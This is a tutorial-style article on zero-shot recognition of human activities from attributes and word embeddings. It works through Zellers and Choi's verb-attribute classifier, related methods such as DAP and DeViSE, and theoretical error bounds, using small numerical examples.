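# Recognising activities never seen in training from attributes learned from language

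## What it means to recognise an activity never seen in training

Zero-shot activity recognition is the task of naming the activity in an image or a video when the system had no labelled examples of that activity during training. *Zero-Shot Activity Recognition with Verb Attribute Induction* (Zellers and Choi, 2017) introduces the task with the verbs "drink" and "swig". A system has learned from many images labelled "drink" and none labelled "swig". It then receives a photograph of someone tipping back a bottle, and "swig" is one of the labels it may choose. Although the system has seen no images of swigging, dictionaries define the verb and people use it in sentences. From such text one can work out that swigging is a moderate movement, that people usually do it alone, that it involves the face, arms and hands, and that it takes less than a minute. If the system has learned from other verbs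 what brief actions of the arms and face tend to look like, it has some basis for choosing "swig" over, for instance, "climb".

The practical motive is the cost of labelling video. In *Transductive Zero-Shot Action Recognition by Word-Vector Embedding*, Xu, Hospedales and Gong (2015) point out that an action clip costs more to label than a photograph, because the annotator typically has to mark where and when the action happens, and that the list of actions people want recognised keeps growing. For new activities, zero-shot methods use descriptions of the classes instead of labelled clips, and describing a few hundred activities takes far less effort than labelling tens or hundreds of thousands of videos.

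### The basic terms

A seen class is an activity label with labelled images or videos in training, and an unseen class is a label without any. In the notation of *Novel Semantic Prompting for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2026), the full set of labels is $\mathcal{Y} = \mathcal{Y}_s \cup \mathcal{Y}_u$, where the seen set $\mathcal{Y}_s$ and the unseen set $\mathcal{Y}_u$ share no labels. Training uses labelled examples from $\mathcal{Y}_s$ only, and the test examples come from $\mathcal{Y}_u$. In the standard test, the candidate answers also come from $\mathcal{Y}_u$, though some tests mix seen and unseen labels. Leaving out the seen labels makes the task easier, because a system that has to recognise the unseen class "swig" does not have to tell it from the seen class "drink".

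The image encoder is the neural network that turns an image into a vector of features, a list of numbers summarising what the image looks like. Zellers and Choi's encoder produces 2,048 numbers per image. A further step has to connect these numbers to labels, and for unseen labels that step uses language or attributes.

An attribute is a property of an action that many verbs share, such as "uses the arms" or "usually done alone". The list of attribute values that stands for one verb is its attribute signature. Liu, Kuipers and Savarese (2011), in *Recognizing Human Actions by Attributes*, give signatures for walking and for swinging a golf club, which include these values:

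| Attribute | Walking | Golf swing |
|---|---|---|
| Related to indoor scenes | yes | no |
| Related to outdoor scenes | yes | yes |
| Body travels from place to place | yes | no |
| Torso moves up and down | no | no |
| Torso twists | no | yes |
| Stick-like tool | no | yes |

Transfer is possible because classes share attributes, and Liu and colleagues say that success depends heavily on whether they do. They list movement from place to place as an attribute of walking, crawling and jumping forward. A detector for that movement can learn from videos of walking and then help recognise crawling, even if the training set contains no crawling. An attribute that occurs in only one class does not help recognise any other class.

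Attribute values are called gold attributes if human annotators supply them, and predicted attributes if a model infers them from text about the verb. The system needs predicted attributes to recognise new verbs such as "swig" without a person annotating each one.

A word embedding is a vector for a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Zellers and Choi use GloVe, a published set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Similar verbs should occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. For example, "swig" and "drink" should both appear near words for bottles and beverages. The individual numbers in the vector, unlike the entries in an attribute signature, don't stand for readable properties such as "uses the arms".

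Studies often report top-1 accuracy, the share of test items whose true label is the system's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true label is among its first five guesses. The accuracy expected by chance depends on the number of candidate labels. Zellers and Choi's test has 96 unseen verbs as candidates, so one random guess is right 1.04% of the time, and five different random guesses include the right label 5.2% of the time. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, only two classes at a time were unseen, so a random guess is right 50% of the time. Accuracies from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

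### Why the system needs side information

To recognise unseen classes better than chance on average, a system needs some information about them beyond their places on the list of answers. Suppose a system trains on 379 verbs and then receives 96 new labels as bare code numbers, from 380 to 475. If the experimenter swaps the codes for swigging and climbing, the system gives the same answers as before, because its training images have not changed, but the correct answers are now different. Averaged over all possible numberings, its accuracy is exactly chance. A capable system might still sort the test images into sensible groups, with the bottles in one and the ladders in another, but it could not tell which code belongs to which group. *Zero-Shot Action Recognition in Videos* (Estevam, Pedrini and Menotti, 2019), a survey of the field, accordingly treats this side information as a required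 part of every method, and uses the word "prototype" for whatever stands in for the missing examples of a class.

*Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) lists three requirements for a class representation: it should contain enough information to tell the classes apart, be predictable from the image, and lead to one label without ambiguity. Representations of verbs can fail either of the first two. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, no attribute separated jogging from running, so even perfect attribute predictions would have left the two tied. A property such as how long an action usually lasts can distinguish verbs well, but a picture gives little evidence of it.

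Three kinds of side information matter most for activities. The oldest is the attribute table, with one row per class and one column per attribute. People can read and correct it, but someone has to choose the attributes and fill in a row for every class. Tables also tend to be specific to one dataset. Xu and colleagues note that the attribute sets for two common video collections, UCF101 and Olympic Sports, did not overlap, so the annotation of one did not help with the other.

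Word embeddings remove that labour. *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013) used them for objects in place of hand-made attributes, with the stated aim of modelling how people identify a thing they have only read about. Adding a class requires only its name. However, the vector comes from text alone, and *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) argues that such vectors are barely aligned with visual information. A name can also be ambiguous. *Enhancing Spatio-Temporal Zero-shot Action Recognition with Language-driven Description Attributes* (2025) shows a video of a salsa spin that a model labelled "swing" or "tennis swing", and attributes the error to the several senses of "swing".

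Written descriptions, the third kind, are sentences or phrases that describe the activity. They can make clear which sense of a word is meant, and they don't require a list of attributes fixed in advance. People once had to write them or collect them from the web, but a language model can now write them. In *CEZSAR*, Estevam, Laroca and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 for one sentence per action, with a definition and the usual objects and places. Such sentences are the usual form of side information in vision-language models, which learn from images or videos paired with text.

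### From animals to actions

The attribute approach began with objects. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) observed that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object, and that labelled image collections existed for very few of them. They proposed recognising a new class from a human-specified description made up of attributes such as shape, colour or even geographic information. A system can learn these attributes beforehand from images unrelated to the new class, and then needs no further training to recognise it. To test this, they assembled Animals with Attributes, which according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) holds 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. The values go back to a 1991 cognitive science paper and record how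 strongly people associate each attribute with each animal.

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to human actions in 2011 and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. They wrote by hand 22 attributes for a collection of 14 actions, 34 for a combined collection of 21 actions, and 39 for 16 Olympic sports. Most of the examples they give describe bodily movement, such as "leg fold and unfold motion". They worried that this selection was subjective and might miss useful patterns, so they also used an algorithm to discover attributes by grouping low-level video features that tend to occur together. The discovered attributes could supplement the hand-written ones for actions with training videos, but could not replace them for unseen actions, which need attributes that language can express. A person can say whether golf involves a twisting torso without watching any golf, but not what value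 golf should have on an unnamed cluster of video features.

Twenty-one actions are a small fraction of the actions English verbs describe, and most of these were simple physical movements. Zellers and Choi worked with still images of 504 verbs, using 379 as seen classes, 96 as unseen classes, and 29 to tune the models.

### Why actions are harder than objects

One verb can cover scenes that look almost nothing alike. The 504 verbs come from imSitu, an image collection that Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi built for *Situation Recognition* (2016) to record who does what to what, with which tool and where. Their first example is "clipping", which covers both a man shearing a sheep in a field and a vet trimming a dog's claws in a room. Images of "taxiing", by contrast, nearly all show a plane on the tarmac, as *Situation Recognition with Graph Neural Networks* (2017) observes, while images of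 "rubbing" or "twisting" can look quite unlike one another. Different verbs can also share a scene. *Rethinking the Two-Stage Framework for Grounded Situation Recognition* (2021) gives browsing, shopping and selling as an easily confused group.

Part of the difficulty is that verbs and actions do not match one to one, which is why *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (Ronchi and Perona, 2015) treats them separately. "Spread" can mean putting jam on toast or a group of people moving apart, and "spreading butter" and "buttering" are two names for the same action. Side information about a verb describes the word, so for a word like "spread" it blends several actions when the photograph shows only one.

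The properties of actions are also harder to see. Zellers and Choi contrast them with the colour, shape and texture of objects, which are easy to list and can be reliably detected by vision systems. Yatskar and colleagues asked annotators which of 9,683 candidate verbs people could reliably recognise in images, and the annotators accepted 1,053 (10.9%). This low share somewhat overstates the problem, since annotators rejected some verbs only because they were technical or obscure, such as "insufflating". But they rejected others because there is nothing definite to photograph, as with "presuming", or because a picture can only suggest the act, as with "thinking".

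Even a visible attribute may hold for some instances of an action and not others, whereas almost any photograph of a zebra shows stripes. Liu and colleagues point out that only some people swing their arms when they walk, and that the "jumping forward" videos in one of their datasets had a big pendulum-like arm movement that was missing from the same action in another. They also doubted that one could mine attributes of verbs from dictionaries and the web, as others had done for nouns, because verbs lack the well-built hierarchy that nouns have, in which a dalmatian is a dog and a dog is a mammal.

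Finally, a still image does not show how an action unfolds over time. In Ronchi and Perona's example, a hand holding a pen at a desk may be picking the pen up or putting it down. They class "open" and "close" as actions that only a sequence of frames can show. Video supplies the missing information but makes the learning problem harder. Every zero-shot method learns a connection between visual features and side information on the seen classes, then applies it to unseen classes that look different, a mismatch known as domain shift. Xu and colleagues argue that domain shift is worse for actions in video than for still images, because features that extend over space and time are more complex, and so is their relation to meaning.

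### Inductive and transductive settings

One response to domain shift is to give the system unlabelled test data during training. Zero-shot experiments fall into two settings, depending on whether this is allowed. In the inductive setting, the system trains on labelled examples of the seen classes and has only side information about the unseen classes. *A Generative Approach to Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Action Recognition* (2018) defines the transductive setting as one in which unlabelled data from the unseen classes is also available during training.

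The advantage can be large in principle. Suppose the vector that text supplies for "swig" lies a little away from the images of swigging. An inductive system cannot detect this error. A transductive system has all the test images, so it can identify a group of them near the "swig" vector but off to one side, and move the vector towards the group. Xu and colleagues use a correction of this kind, called self-training. They also use the unlabelled test videos earlier, while learning the mapping from visual features to word vectors, so that the mapping varies smoothly over the test videos as well as the training ones.

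Xu and colleagues defend the transductive setting as realistic for a service such as YouTube, which receives videos in large batches and can process a batch together before tagging it. That seems fair for an archive, but it does not fit a camera that has to name an action as it happens, so transductive and inductive accuracies measure different abilities. Zellers and Choi, whose own method is inductive, mistakenly describe the transductive setting as one with access to the "test labels". Systems in both settings have the list of candidate names. The transductive system also has the test videos, but it still has to work out which name goes with which video.

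## How a table of attributes connects images to new verbs

In Zellers and Choi's attribute classifier, each row of a table holds one verb's attribute values. Learned weights turn an image into a score for each attribute, and the table turns those scores into verb scores.

### From image to verb

The calculation starts with the image encoder, $g$. Zellers and Choi took ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network already trained to name objects, and trained it further on photographs of the 379 seen verbs. They then removed its last layer, which outputs verb labels, and kept the 2,048 features that feed into it. For an image $z$, these features are $g(z)$.

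A matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{W}$, turns the features into attribute scores. A yes-or-no attribute such as "uses the arms" has one row of 2,048 weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the features. A high score counts as evidence for the attribute, a strongly negative score counts as evidence against it, and a score near zero counts as little evidence either way. Four of the 24 attributes, including duration, have five possible values with one row each, so $\mathbf{W}$ has 40 rows and about 82,000 weights in total.

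The table $\mathbf{A}$ has one row per verb and the same 40 columns. An entry is +1 if the verb has that attribute value and −1 if it does not. To score a verb, the classifier multiplies each attribute score by the verb's entry and adds up the results. Finally, a softmax turns the verb scores into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In one line,

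$$P(\cdot \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \mathbf{A}^{(k)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(k)}\,g(z)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{A}^{(k)}$ and $\mathbf{W}^{(k)}$ are the parts of the table and the weights that belong to attribute $k$.

Suppose there are only three attributes (arms used, high motion, social), and a photograph of someone tipping back a bottle gets the attribute scores 2, −1 and −1.5. The signature of "swig" is (+1, −1, −1), so its score is 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. The two absent attributes help here, because the image gives evidence against both. The same sum for two other verbs gives:

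| Verb | Arms used | High motion | Social | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swig | +1 | −1 | −1 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| hug | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| run | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.002 |

Coding an absent attribute as 0 instead of −1 would change the scores to 2, 0.5 and −1. The gaps between them would be half as large, but doubling the weights would restore exactly the same probabilities.

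This calculation requires no training images of "swig". An ordinary classifier must learn a separate set of 2,048 weights for each verb from images of that verb. Here, all verbs share $\mathbf{W}$, and each verb's weights are calculated from $\mathbf{W}$ and the verb's row of the table. At test time, Zellers and Choi replace the 379 rows for seen verbs with 96 rows for unseen ones and keep $\mathbf{W}$ unchanged. Adding another verb only requires another row. This set-up is still used for objects. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025), for example, starts from a human-defined attribute vector for every class.

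If "sip" is added to the toy example, it has the same signature as "swig" on these three attributes. It therefore also scores 4.5, and the probabilities become 0.49 for each of them and 0.02 for "hug". The two scores are equal for every image, so a better photograph, a better encoder or more training would not break the tie. Three yes-or-no attributes allow only eight signatures, so they can separate at most eight verbs. Separating 96 verbs takes at least seven such attributes, and in practice many more, because real verbs do not spread evenly over the possible signatures.

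### Training the weights on verb labels

Annotators gave attribute values to verbs, not to individual photographs. To learn $\mathbf{W}$, Zellers and Choi minimise the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct verb a low probability. If a photograph of hugging gets too high a score for "drink", training changes $\mathbf{W}$ to raise the score for "hug" relative to "drink". Attributes with the same value for both verbs cancel out of this difference. If the two verbs differ only in being social, the comparison between them changes only the social score. The weights for an attribute are therefore learned from contrasts between verbs that have it and verbs that lack it. Training adjusts these weights to separate verbs, whether or not they detect the attribute accurately.

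Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), the method of Lampert and colleagues, trains for the attributes instead. Each attribute gets its own classifier, which estimates the probability that an image shows it. Only afterwards does the method combine these probabilities into a class. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give the rule as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)},$$

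where $a_m^c$ is the value of attribute $m$ for class $c$. The denominator is the frequency of that value among the training classes. If 90% of the seen verbs use the arms, a 90% probability of arms in a new image is no evidence for any particular verb, and the division removes its effect.

For yes-or-no attributes, and leaving out the denominator, multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding scores weighted by +1 or −1. In the toy example, each score $s$ can be turned into a probability with $e^s/(e^s+e^{-s})$. The photograph's probabilities are then 0.98 for arms, 0.12 for high motion and 0.05 for social. The product for "swig" is 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.95, or about 0.82, compared with 0.04 for "hug" and 0.002 for "run". Dividing each product by their total gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, the same results as before. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they learn the attribute scores.

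In *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches on animals and birds, using the same image features for both. Training through the class labels reached 48.5% top-1 accuracy on ten unseen animal classes, against 41.0% for DAP, and 26.9% on fifty unseen bird classes, against 12.3%. However, it did not predict the attributes themselves any better. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. Both methods averaged 72.7% on the animals, and DAP did better on the birds, with 64.8% against 59.4%.

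Only part of the gain in class accuracy came from the training objective. The better figures used graded attribute values, such as the average of ten students' votes, which DAP cannot easily use. With yes-or-no values, training through class labels reached at most 44.8% on the animals and 22.8% on the birds. Both results still beat DAP, but on the animals the gain is only about half as large as with graded values.

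DAP also multiplies its probabilities as if the attributes were independent. Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, object that "terrestrial" and "farm" are related in animals. For verbs, "uses the legs" and "high motion" often occur together, so DAP would count largely the same visual evidence twice. A classifier trained on verb labels also adds up scores, but it learns all the weights together and can reduce the weights on overlapping evidence.

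Romera-Paredes and Torr's own method has the same two layers as Zellers and Choi's, a learned one from features to attributes and a fixed one from attributes to classes. It replaces the softmax with squared error. Let $X$ hold the training images' features, one column per image, $S$ the seen classes' signatures, one column per class, and $Y$ the labels, with +1 for an image's own class and −1 for the others. The learned matrix $V$, which does the work of $\mathbf{W}$, minimises

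$$\|X^\top V S - Y\|^2 + \gamma\|VS\|^2 + \lambda\|X^\top V\|^2 + \beta\|V\|^2 .$$

The $\gamma$ term limits the size of each class's weights, so that no class wins merely because its numbers are large. The $\lambda$ term limits how widely the attribute scores vary over the training images, in the hope that they will also behave well on different images. The $\beta$ term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. If $\beta = \gamma\lambda$, the solution is a single formula,

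$$V = (XX^\top + \gamma I)^{-1}\,X\,Y\,S^\top\,(SS^\top + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

and a new image $x$ gets the class whose signature $s$ makes $x^\top V s$ largest. With 2,000 training images of animals, this took 4.12 seconds, where an earlier version of Akata and colleagues' method took more than 11 hours, and the accuracy was higher (44.8% against 40.2%). The penalties mattered. In another test on the animals, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 45.0% when Romera-Paredes and Torr kept only the $\beta$ term.

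The method did no better than DAP on a collection with 65 attributes and 20 training classes, and Romera-Paredes and Torr suspect it had too few classes for so many attributes. Algebra supports this explanation, because 20 signatures cover at most 20 independent combinations of the 65 attributes. The class labels therefore leave most combinations undetermined, and a new class may well depend on one of those. Zellers and Choi avoid this problem because they have 379 seen verbs for 40 attribute columns.

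### Word embeddings in place of the table

The columns of the table don't have to be readable attributes. Xian and colleagues write a whole family of methods in the form

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \phi(y),$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the image's features, $\phi(y)$ is any vector that represents the class, and $F$ is the score. In the embedding-only version of Zellers and Choi's classifier, the row for each verb is its GloVe vector and the softmax stays as it was. "Swig" and "sip" then no longer tie, because their vectors differ.

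In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues used word embeddings in this way to recognise objects. A learned matrix $M$ maps the image's features $v$ to a vector of the same length as a word embedding, and training tries to make this vector more similar to the embedding of the correct label than to that of any other. For an image whose correct label has the embedding $t_{\text{label}}$, the loss is

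$$\sum_{j \neq \text{label}} \max\big[0,\; 0.1 - t_{\text{label}} M v + t_j M v\big].$$

Suppose an image's similarity is 0.62 to the correct label "drink", 0.55 to "pour" and 0.30 to "climb". "Climb" adds nothing to the loss because it trails "drink" by more than the margin of 0.1. "Pour" trails by only 0.07, so it adds 0.03, and training widens the gap. This is a ranking loss. Frome and colleagues also tried squared error, which pulls the image's vector towards the correct word's vector, and consistently got about half the accuracy. Their explanation is that the system answers with the nearest label, and squared error can bring an image close to "drink" while leaving it even closer to "pour".

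Attributes and embeddings can also work together. Zellers and Choi's combined model adds the two sets of verb scores before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \mathbf{A}^{(k)}\mathbf{W}^{(k)} g(z) + \mathbf{A}^{emb}\mathbf{W}^{emb} g(z)\Big).$$

In the toy example, "swig" and "sip" each have an attribute score of 4.5. If the embedding part gives them 1.2 and 0.4, the totals are 5.7 and 4.9, and "swig" is about 2.2 times as probable as "sip". Attributes can likewise help distinguish two verbs with similar embeddings if one is social and the other solitary.

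When Zellers and Choi trained the combined model on the sum alone, it easily overfitted, doing well on the seen verbs and badly on new ones. They presume that the two parts had adapted to each other too closely. The attribute part could, for instance, score "drink" much too high if the embedding part scored it correspondingly low. These errors would cancel on the seen verbs, but not necessarily on the new verb "swig". They therefore trained on three equally weighted losses: the cross-entropy of the attribute part alone, of the embedding part alone, and of the sum. Each part then has to recognise the seen verbs without the other correcting its errors.

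They also ran the trained model twice on each test image, once with gold attributes in the table and once with predicted ones, and multiplied the two probabilities for each verb. This makes the result depend less on a single choice of value when an attribute has more than one defensible value.

### What has to be true for a new verb

The classifier can score a new verb correctly only if the image shows the verb's attributes, the verb's row in the table is correct and differs from the other candidates' rows, and the attribute weights work as well on images of the new verb as on images of the seen verbs. If any of these conditions fails, the classifier still gives an answer, possibly with high probability.

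The classifier can go wrong when an attribute isn't visible in the image. The bottle photograph might hold no real evidence about whether the act is social, yet something irrelevant, such as a second person in the background, could change the social score from −1.5 to +1.5. "Hug" would then score 4.5 and "swig" 1.5, and the classifier would give "hug" a probability of 0.95. Training offers some protection, since an attribute that never helps to separate the seen verbs should end up with small weights. But it doesn't help if the attribute goes along with something visible in the training images, such as crowds, that is unrelated to it in the new ones. Akata and colleagues found animal attributes with an area under the curve below 50% on the unseen classes, which means that images with the attribute scored lower than images without it more often than not.

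The row for a new verb can also be wrong. If an annotator marks "swig" as social, its signature becomes identical to that of "hug", and the two verbs tie even if every attribute score is perfect. Such errors are a real concern for verbs because Zellers and Choi's annotators had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, so even the gold table contains many debatable entries.

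Romera-Paredes and Torr tested how well their method tolerates errors in the table. In artificial data with 100 attributes, they replaced the values of up to 45 with coin flips, and their method withstood this better than DAP. But they randomised those attributes for the training classes as well as the new ones, so training could give the useless attributes little weight. An attribute that is wrong only for the new verb "swig" keeps its full weight, because the training data contain no sign of the error.

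Weights that work on the seen verbs may also fail on new ones, a problem the previous section called domain shift. If most seen verbs that use the arms are like "wave" and "throw", the weights for "arms used" may detect raised arms and give a low score to someone knitting. Romera-Paredes and Torr derive a limit on the error for new classes that depends on how the seen and unseen signatures are related. If the two sets of signatures are the same, the limit reduces to the one for ordinary classification. If no seen class shares any attribute with any unseen class, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Real problems fall between these two cases, and Romera-Paredes and Torr do not show how to calculate the limit for them from the signatures alone.

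Finally, the signatures have to separate the candidates. "Swig" and "sip" are the extreme case, but near-ties are also harmful, because two verbs that differ in one attribute can be told apart only by the score for that attribute. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2014) likewise notes that general attributes fail when object classes differ only subtly, and that replacing them requires many specific attributes, which makes the data more expensive to collect.

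### How much error the table makes unavoidable

Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022) quantify this last condition in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*. They assume perfect attribute detectors and ask how much error the table can still cause. Each entry in their table is the probability that an image from a given class shows a given attribute. The table doesn't record which attributes occur together, so many different collections of images fit the same table.

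Their example has two classes and two attributes, and each attribute appears in half of the images of each class. The same table could describe two different cases. In the first, images of one class always show both attributes or neither, while images of the other class always show exactly one, so counting the attributes identifies the class every time. In the second, images of both classes always show both attributes or neither, so the attributes carry no information about the class and any rule is wrong half the time.

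For each collection that fits the table, some rule for turning attributes into classes has the lowest possible error. The bound, $Q$, is the highest of these lowest errors:

$$Q = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(A)} \; \min_{g} \; \varepsilon(g, p),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(A)$ is the set of collections that fit the table $A$, and $\varepsilon(g,p)$ is the error of rule $g$ on collection $p$. A method that has only the table cannot rule out the worst collection, so it cannot guarantee an error below $Q$. Mazzetto and colleagues also prove that some rule, possibly one that makes random choices, never has an expected error above $Q$. That is why they call the bound tight.

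With two equally common classes, the formula is short. If attribute $i$ appears with probability $\alpha_i$ in one class and $\beta_i$ in the other, then

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \max_i |\beta_i - \alpha_i|\Big).$$

Suppose the head is tipped back in 80% of images of swigging and 20% of images of sipping, and a bottle appears in 60% of the swigging images and 30% of the sipping images. The larger gap is 0.6, so $Q$ is 0.2. Answering "swig" whenever the head is tipped back, and "sip" otherwise, gives this error rate, because it is wrong for 20% of the images of each verb. The bottle does not lower the guaranteed error rate because its gap is smaller.

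Using more attributes often reduces the error. If three attributes each appeared in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, independently within each class, a majority vote would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. But the table does not rule out that the three always appear together, in which case they are no better than one, so the error guarantee stays at 20%.

For a table of +1 and −1 entries like Zellers and Choi's, the formula has only two possible results. Read literally, each entry means that either all images of a verb show the attribute or none do. Two verbs with different signatures then have a gap of 1 and a bound of zero, and two with the same signature have a bound of one half. The bound of zero can be trusted only if the entries hold for every image. Zellers and Choi note that "open" usually involves the hands, but not when someone opens their eyes. A table of frequencies would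 give a more realistic bound, but someone would have to estimate those frequencies for verbs that have no labelled images.

For more than two classes, the exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of attributes in every class. With 40 yes-or-no columns and 96 verbs, it would need over 100 trillion variables. Mazzetto and colleagues used at most 15 attributes, picking at each step the one that lowered the bound most.

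Mazzetto and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of DAP, Romera-Paredes and Torr's method and several others on four collections of images of objects, birds and scenes. The errors were often well above the bound, most probably because the attribute detectors did not carry over perfectly to the unseen classes. The bound leaves out this source of error, which can be arbitrarily large without assumptions about how the new images differ from the old. When they generated artificial data from the worst case that fitted each table, and removed this domain shift, the methods' errors came close to the bound.

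The two-class formula takes little computation, so it can be run on every pair of classes. On the object collection, the pairs with high bounds were mostly within groups such as animals and vehicles, and both DAP and Romera-Paredes and Torr's method made many of their mistakes within the same groups. None of the four collections contained actions, but running the formula on a frequency table for verbs before training a classifier would show which pairs the attributes can barely separate.

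## Abstract and visually distinct attributes of actions

Mazzetto and colleagues' bound assumes perfect attribute detectors, but some attributes are much easier to detect than others. An attribute is visually distinct if the images that show it share a visual pattern, whatever the verb. A stick-like tool, for example, is long and thin in pictures of both golf and hockey. An attribute is abstract if it has no such pattern. "Takes a few minutes" is true of brushing one's teeth and of frying an egg, but photographs of the two share nothing obvious from which a classifier could learn the attribute.

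Many attributes fall between these two extremes. Most photographs of people include arms, so to assign "uses the arms" the classifier has to judge whether the person is using them to perform the action. "Social" often goes with two people facing each other, but people also telephone each other from separate rooms. Some attribute lists include more than one level of generality. *DAP3D-Net* (2016) annotates computer-generated clips with 33 attributes: 19 describe basic movements of body parts, and 14 describe the motion of the action more generally.

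### Movements and objects at the visible end

The hand-written attributes of Liu and colleagues are among the more visually distinct. Their list of 34 includes "arm only motion" and "leg: up-forward motion". They trained a detector for each attribute, using videos of every action that has the attribute as positive examples and all other videos as negative ones. In one test, the unseen actions were boxing, clapping, jogging, running, walking and waving. The attributes gave an average accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A simple classifier that matches each video to the most similar labelled videos, without attributes, reached 57.1% with ten labelled videos of each action and 65.0% with twenty.

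Even visible movements don't help distinguish two actions that share them. Accuracy on jogging was only 9.0%, because the system mostly labelled it as running. In another test, it labelled 34.5% of the crawling videos as clapping. Liu and colleagues explain that both actions involve alternate arm motion and that crawling had no strong attribute to distinguish it.

Jain, van Gemert and colleagues (2015), in *Objects2action*, objected that attributes such as "torso twist" are difficult to define and cumbersome to annotate. They used objects as the attributes instead. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, estimates how likely each of 15,293 kinds of object is to appear in a video. The score of action $z$ for video $v$ is then

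$$\sum_y p_{vy}\, g_{yz},$$

where $p_{vy}$ is the probability of object $y$ and $g_{yz}$ is the similarity between the word embeddings of the object and the action. These similarities take the place of the attribute table, so nobody has to fill one in. For "kayaking", the useful objects would include a kayak, water and the sea. The sum covers only the ten objects most similar to the action, because thousands of weakly related ones would add noise.

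Jain and colleagues' method needs no action videos for training. Tested separately on each half of the 101 actions in UCF101, it reached 37.3% and 38.9%. Direct Attribute Prediction, with 115 action attributes learned from the opposite half, reached 16.2% and 14.6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that a list of 15,000 objects is likely to contain a few related to any given action, whereas 115 attributes are too few to describe the new actions. That is plausible, but the comparison also changed the visual features. The object scores came from a deep network and the attribute scores from older, hand-designed motion features, so part of the gap may be due to the features rather than the choice of attributes.

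In *Object Priors for Classifying and Localizing Unseen Actions*, Mettes, Thong and Snoek (2021) added information about where objects usually are relative to people. They learned from labelled photographs, for instance, that an umbrella tends to be above a person and a backpack on one. They gave an object more weight if it was in its usual position. On a set of ten sports, this raised accuracy from 27.7% to 29.8%. Their full method also used object scores for the whole scene and reached 36.3% with all 101 UCF101 actions as candidates.

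Accuracy for individual actions varied widely around that average, from 98.1% for bowling and 91.4% for playing the piano to 0% for jumping jacks and lunges, which involve no object. It was also 0% for pizza tossing, even though the object list contained several kinds of pizza, so having the right object on the list isn't always enough. Mettes and colleagues add that objects and their positions may not distinguish throwing a ball from catching one. A system that treats an object as proof of an action can also identify the wrong action.

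### Seven groups of attributes for verbs in general

Zellers and Choi wanted attributes that apply to a wide range of verbs, and took some from linguistics. One group is the aspectual classes from Zeno Vendler's *Verbs and Times* (1957), which sort verbs by how the action or state they describe unfolds over time. "Have" describes a state, in which nothing changes. "Swim" describes an activity, which has no clear point of completion. "Climb" describes an accomplishment, which takes some time to complete, and "jump" describes an achievement, which is complete almost at once.

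The 24 attributes form seven groups, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to see. Zellers and Choi did not measure visibility, so the order and the last column are judgements.

| Group | Number of attributes | What the annotators recorded | What a still image could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 5 | Use of the head, arms, legs, torso or another part | Limbs in a telling position, if they are in the frame |
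| Motion | 1 | None, low, medium or high | Blur, a leaning body, feet off the ground |
| Social dynamics | 1 | Five steps from solitary to social | How many people there are, and whether they touch or face each other |
| Effects | 12 | Whether something moves, changes or stays the same | A result, such as a puddle, but not what was there before |
| Transitivity | 3 | Whether the verb can stand alone, take a person or take a thing | An object in the hand or a person being touched |
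| Duration | 1 | Seconds, minutes, hours, days or no definite time | Indirect clues, such as a tent |
| Aspectual class | 1 | Vendler's four classes | Very little, perhaps a goal such as a summit |

Annotators could also mark a verb's motion or aspectual class as unclear without context. The effects group is large because it covers four outcomes for each of three sentence patterns: the verb alone, the verb with a person as its object, and the verb with a thing as its object.

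Transitivity describes how English speakers use a verb, so it can be clear in language but almost invisible in a picture. The same photograph fits both "she is eating" and "she is eating a sandwich". Transitivity may still help indirectly, because images of actions whose verbs take a thing as their object will often show that thing.

An attribute has to vary between verbs as well as be visible. Zellers and Choi collected annotations for emotions such as happiness and anger, which faces can show, but left them out because most verbs have no strong association with any emotion. Duration has a milder form of this problem. Always guessing the most common duration would be right for 76.6% of the verbs in their test set, compared with 35.1% for the most common level of motion. Duration would therefore separate relatively few verbs even if a camera could record it, while motion is both more informative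 about the verb and easier to see.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Zellers and Choi built the table from the verbs in imSitu and others found in movie descriptions and film scripts. Crowd workers removed verbs that were too abstract or not meant literally, then annotated the rest. The table covers 1,710 verb templates, which contain 1,203 distinct verbs. A template is a verb with or without a particle, so "put" and "put up" have separate rows.

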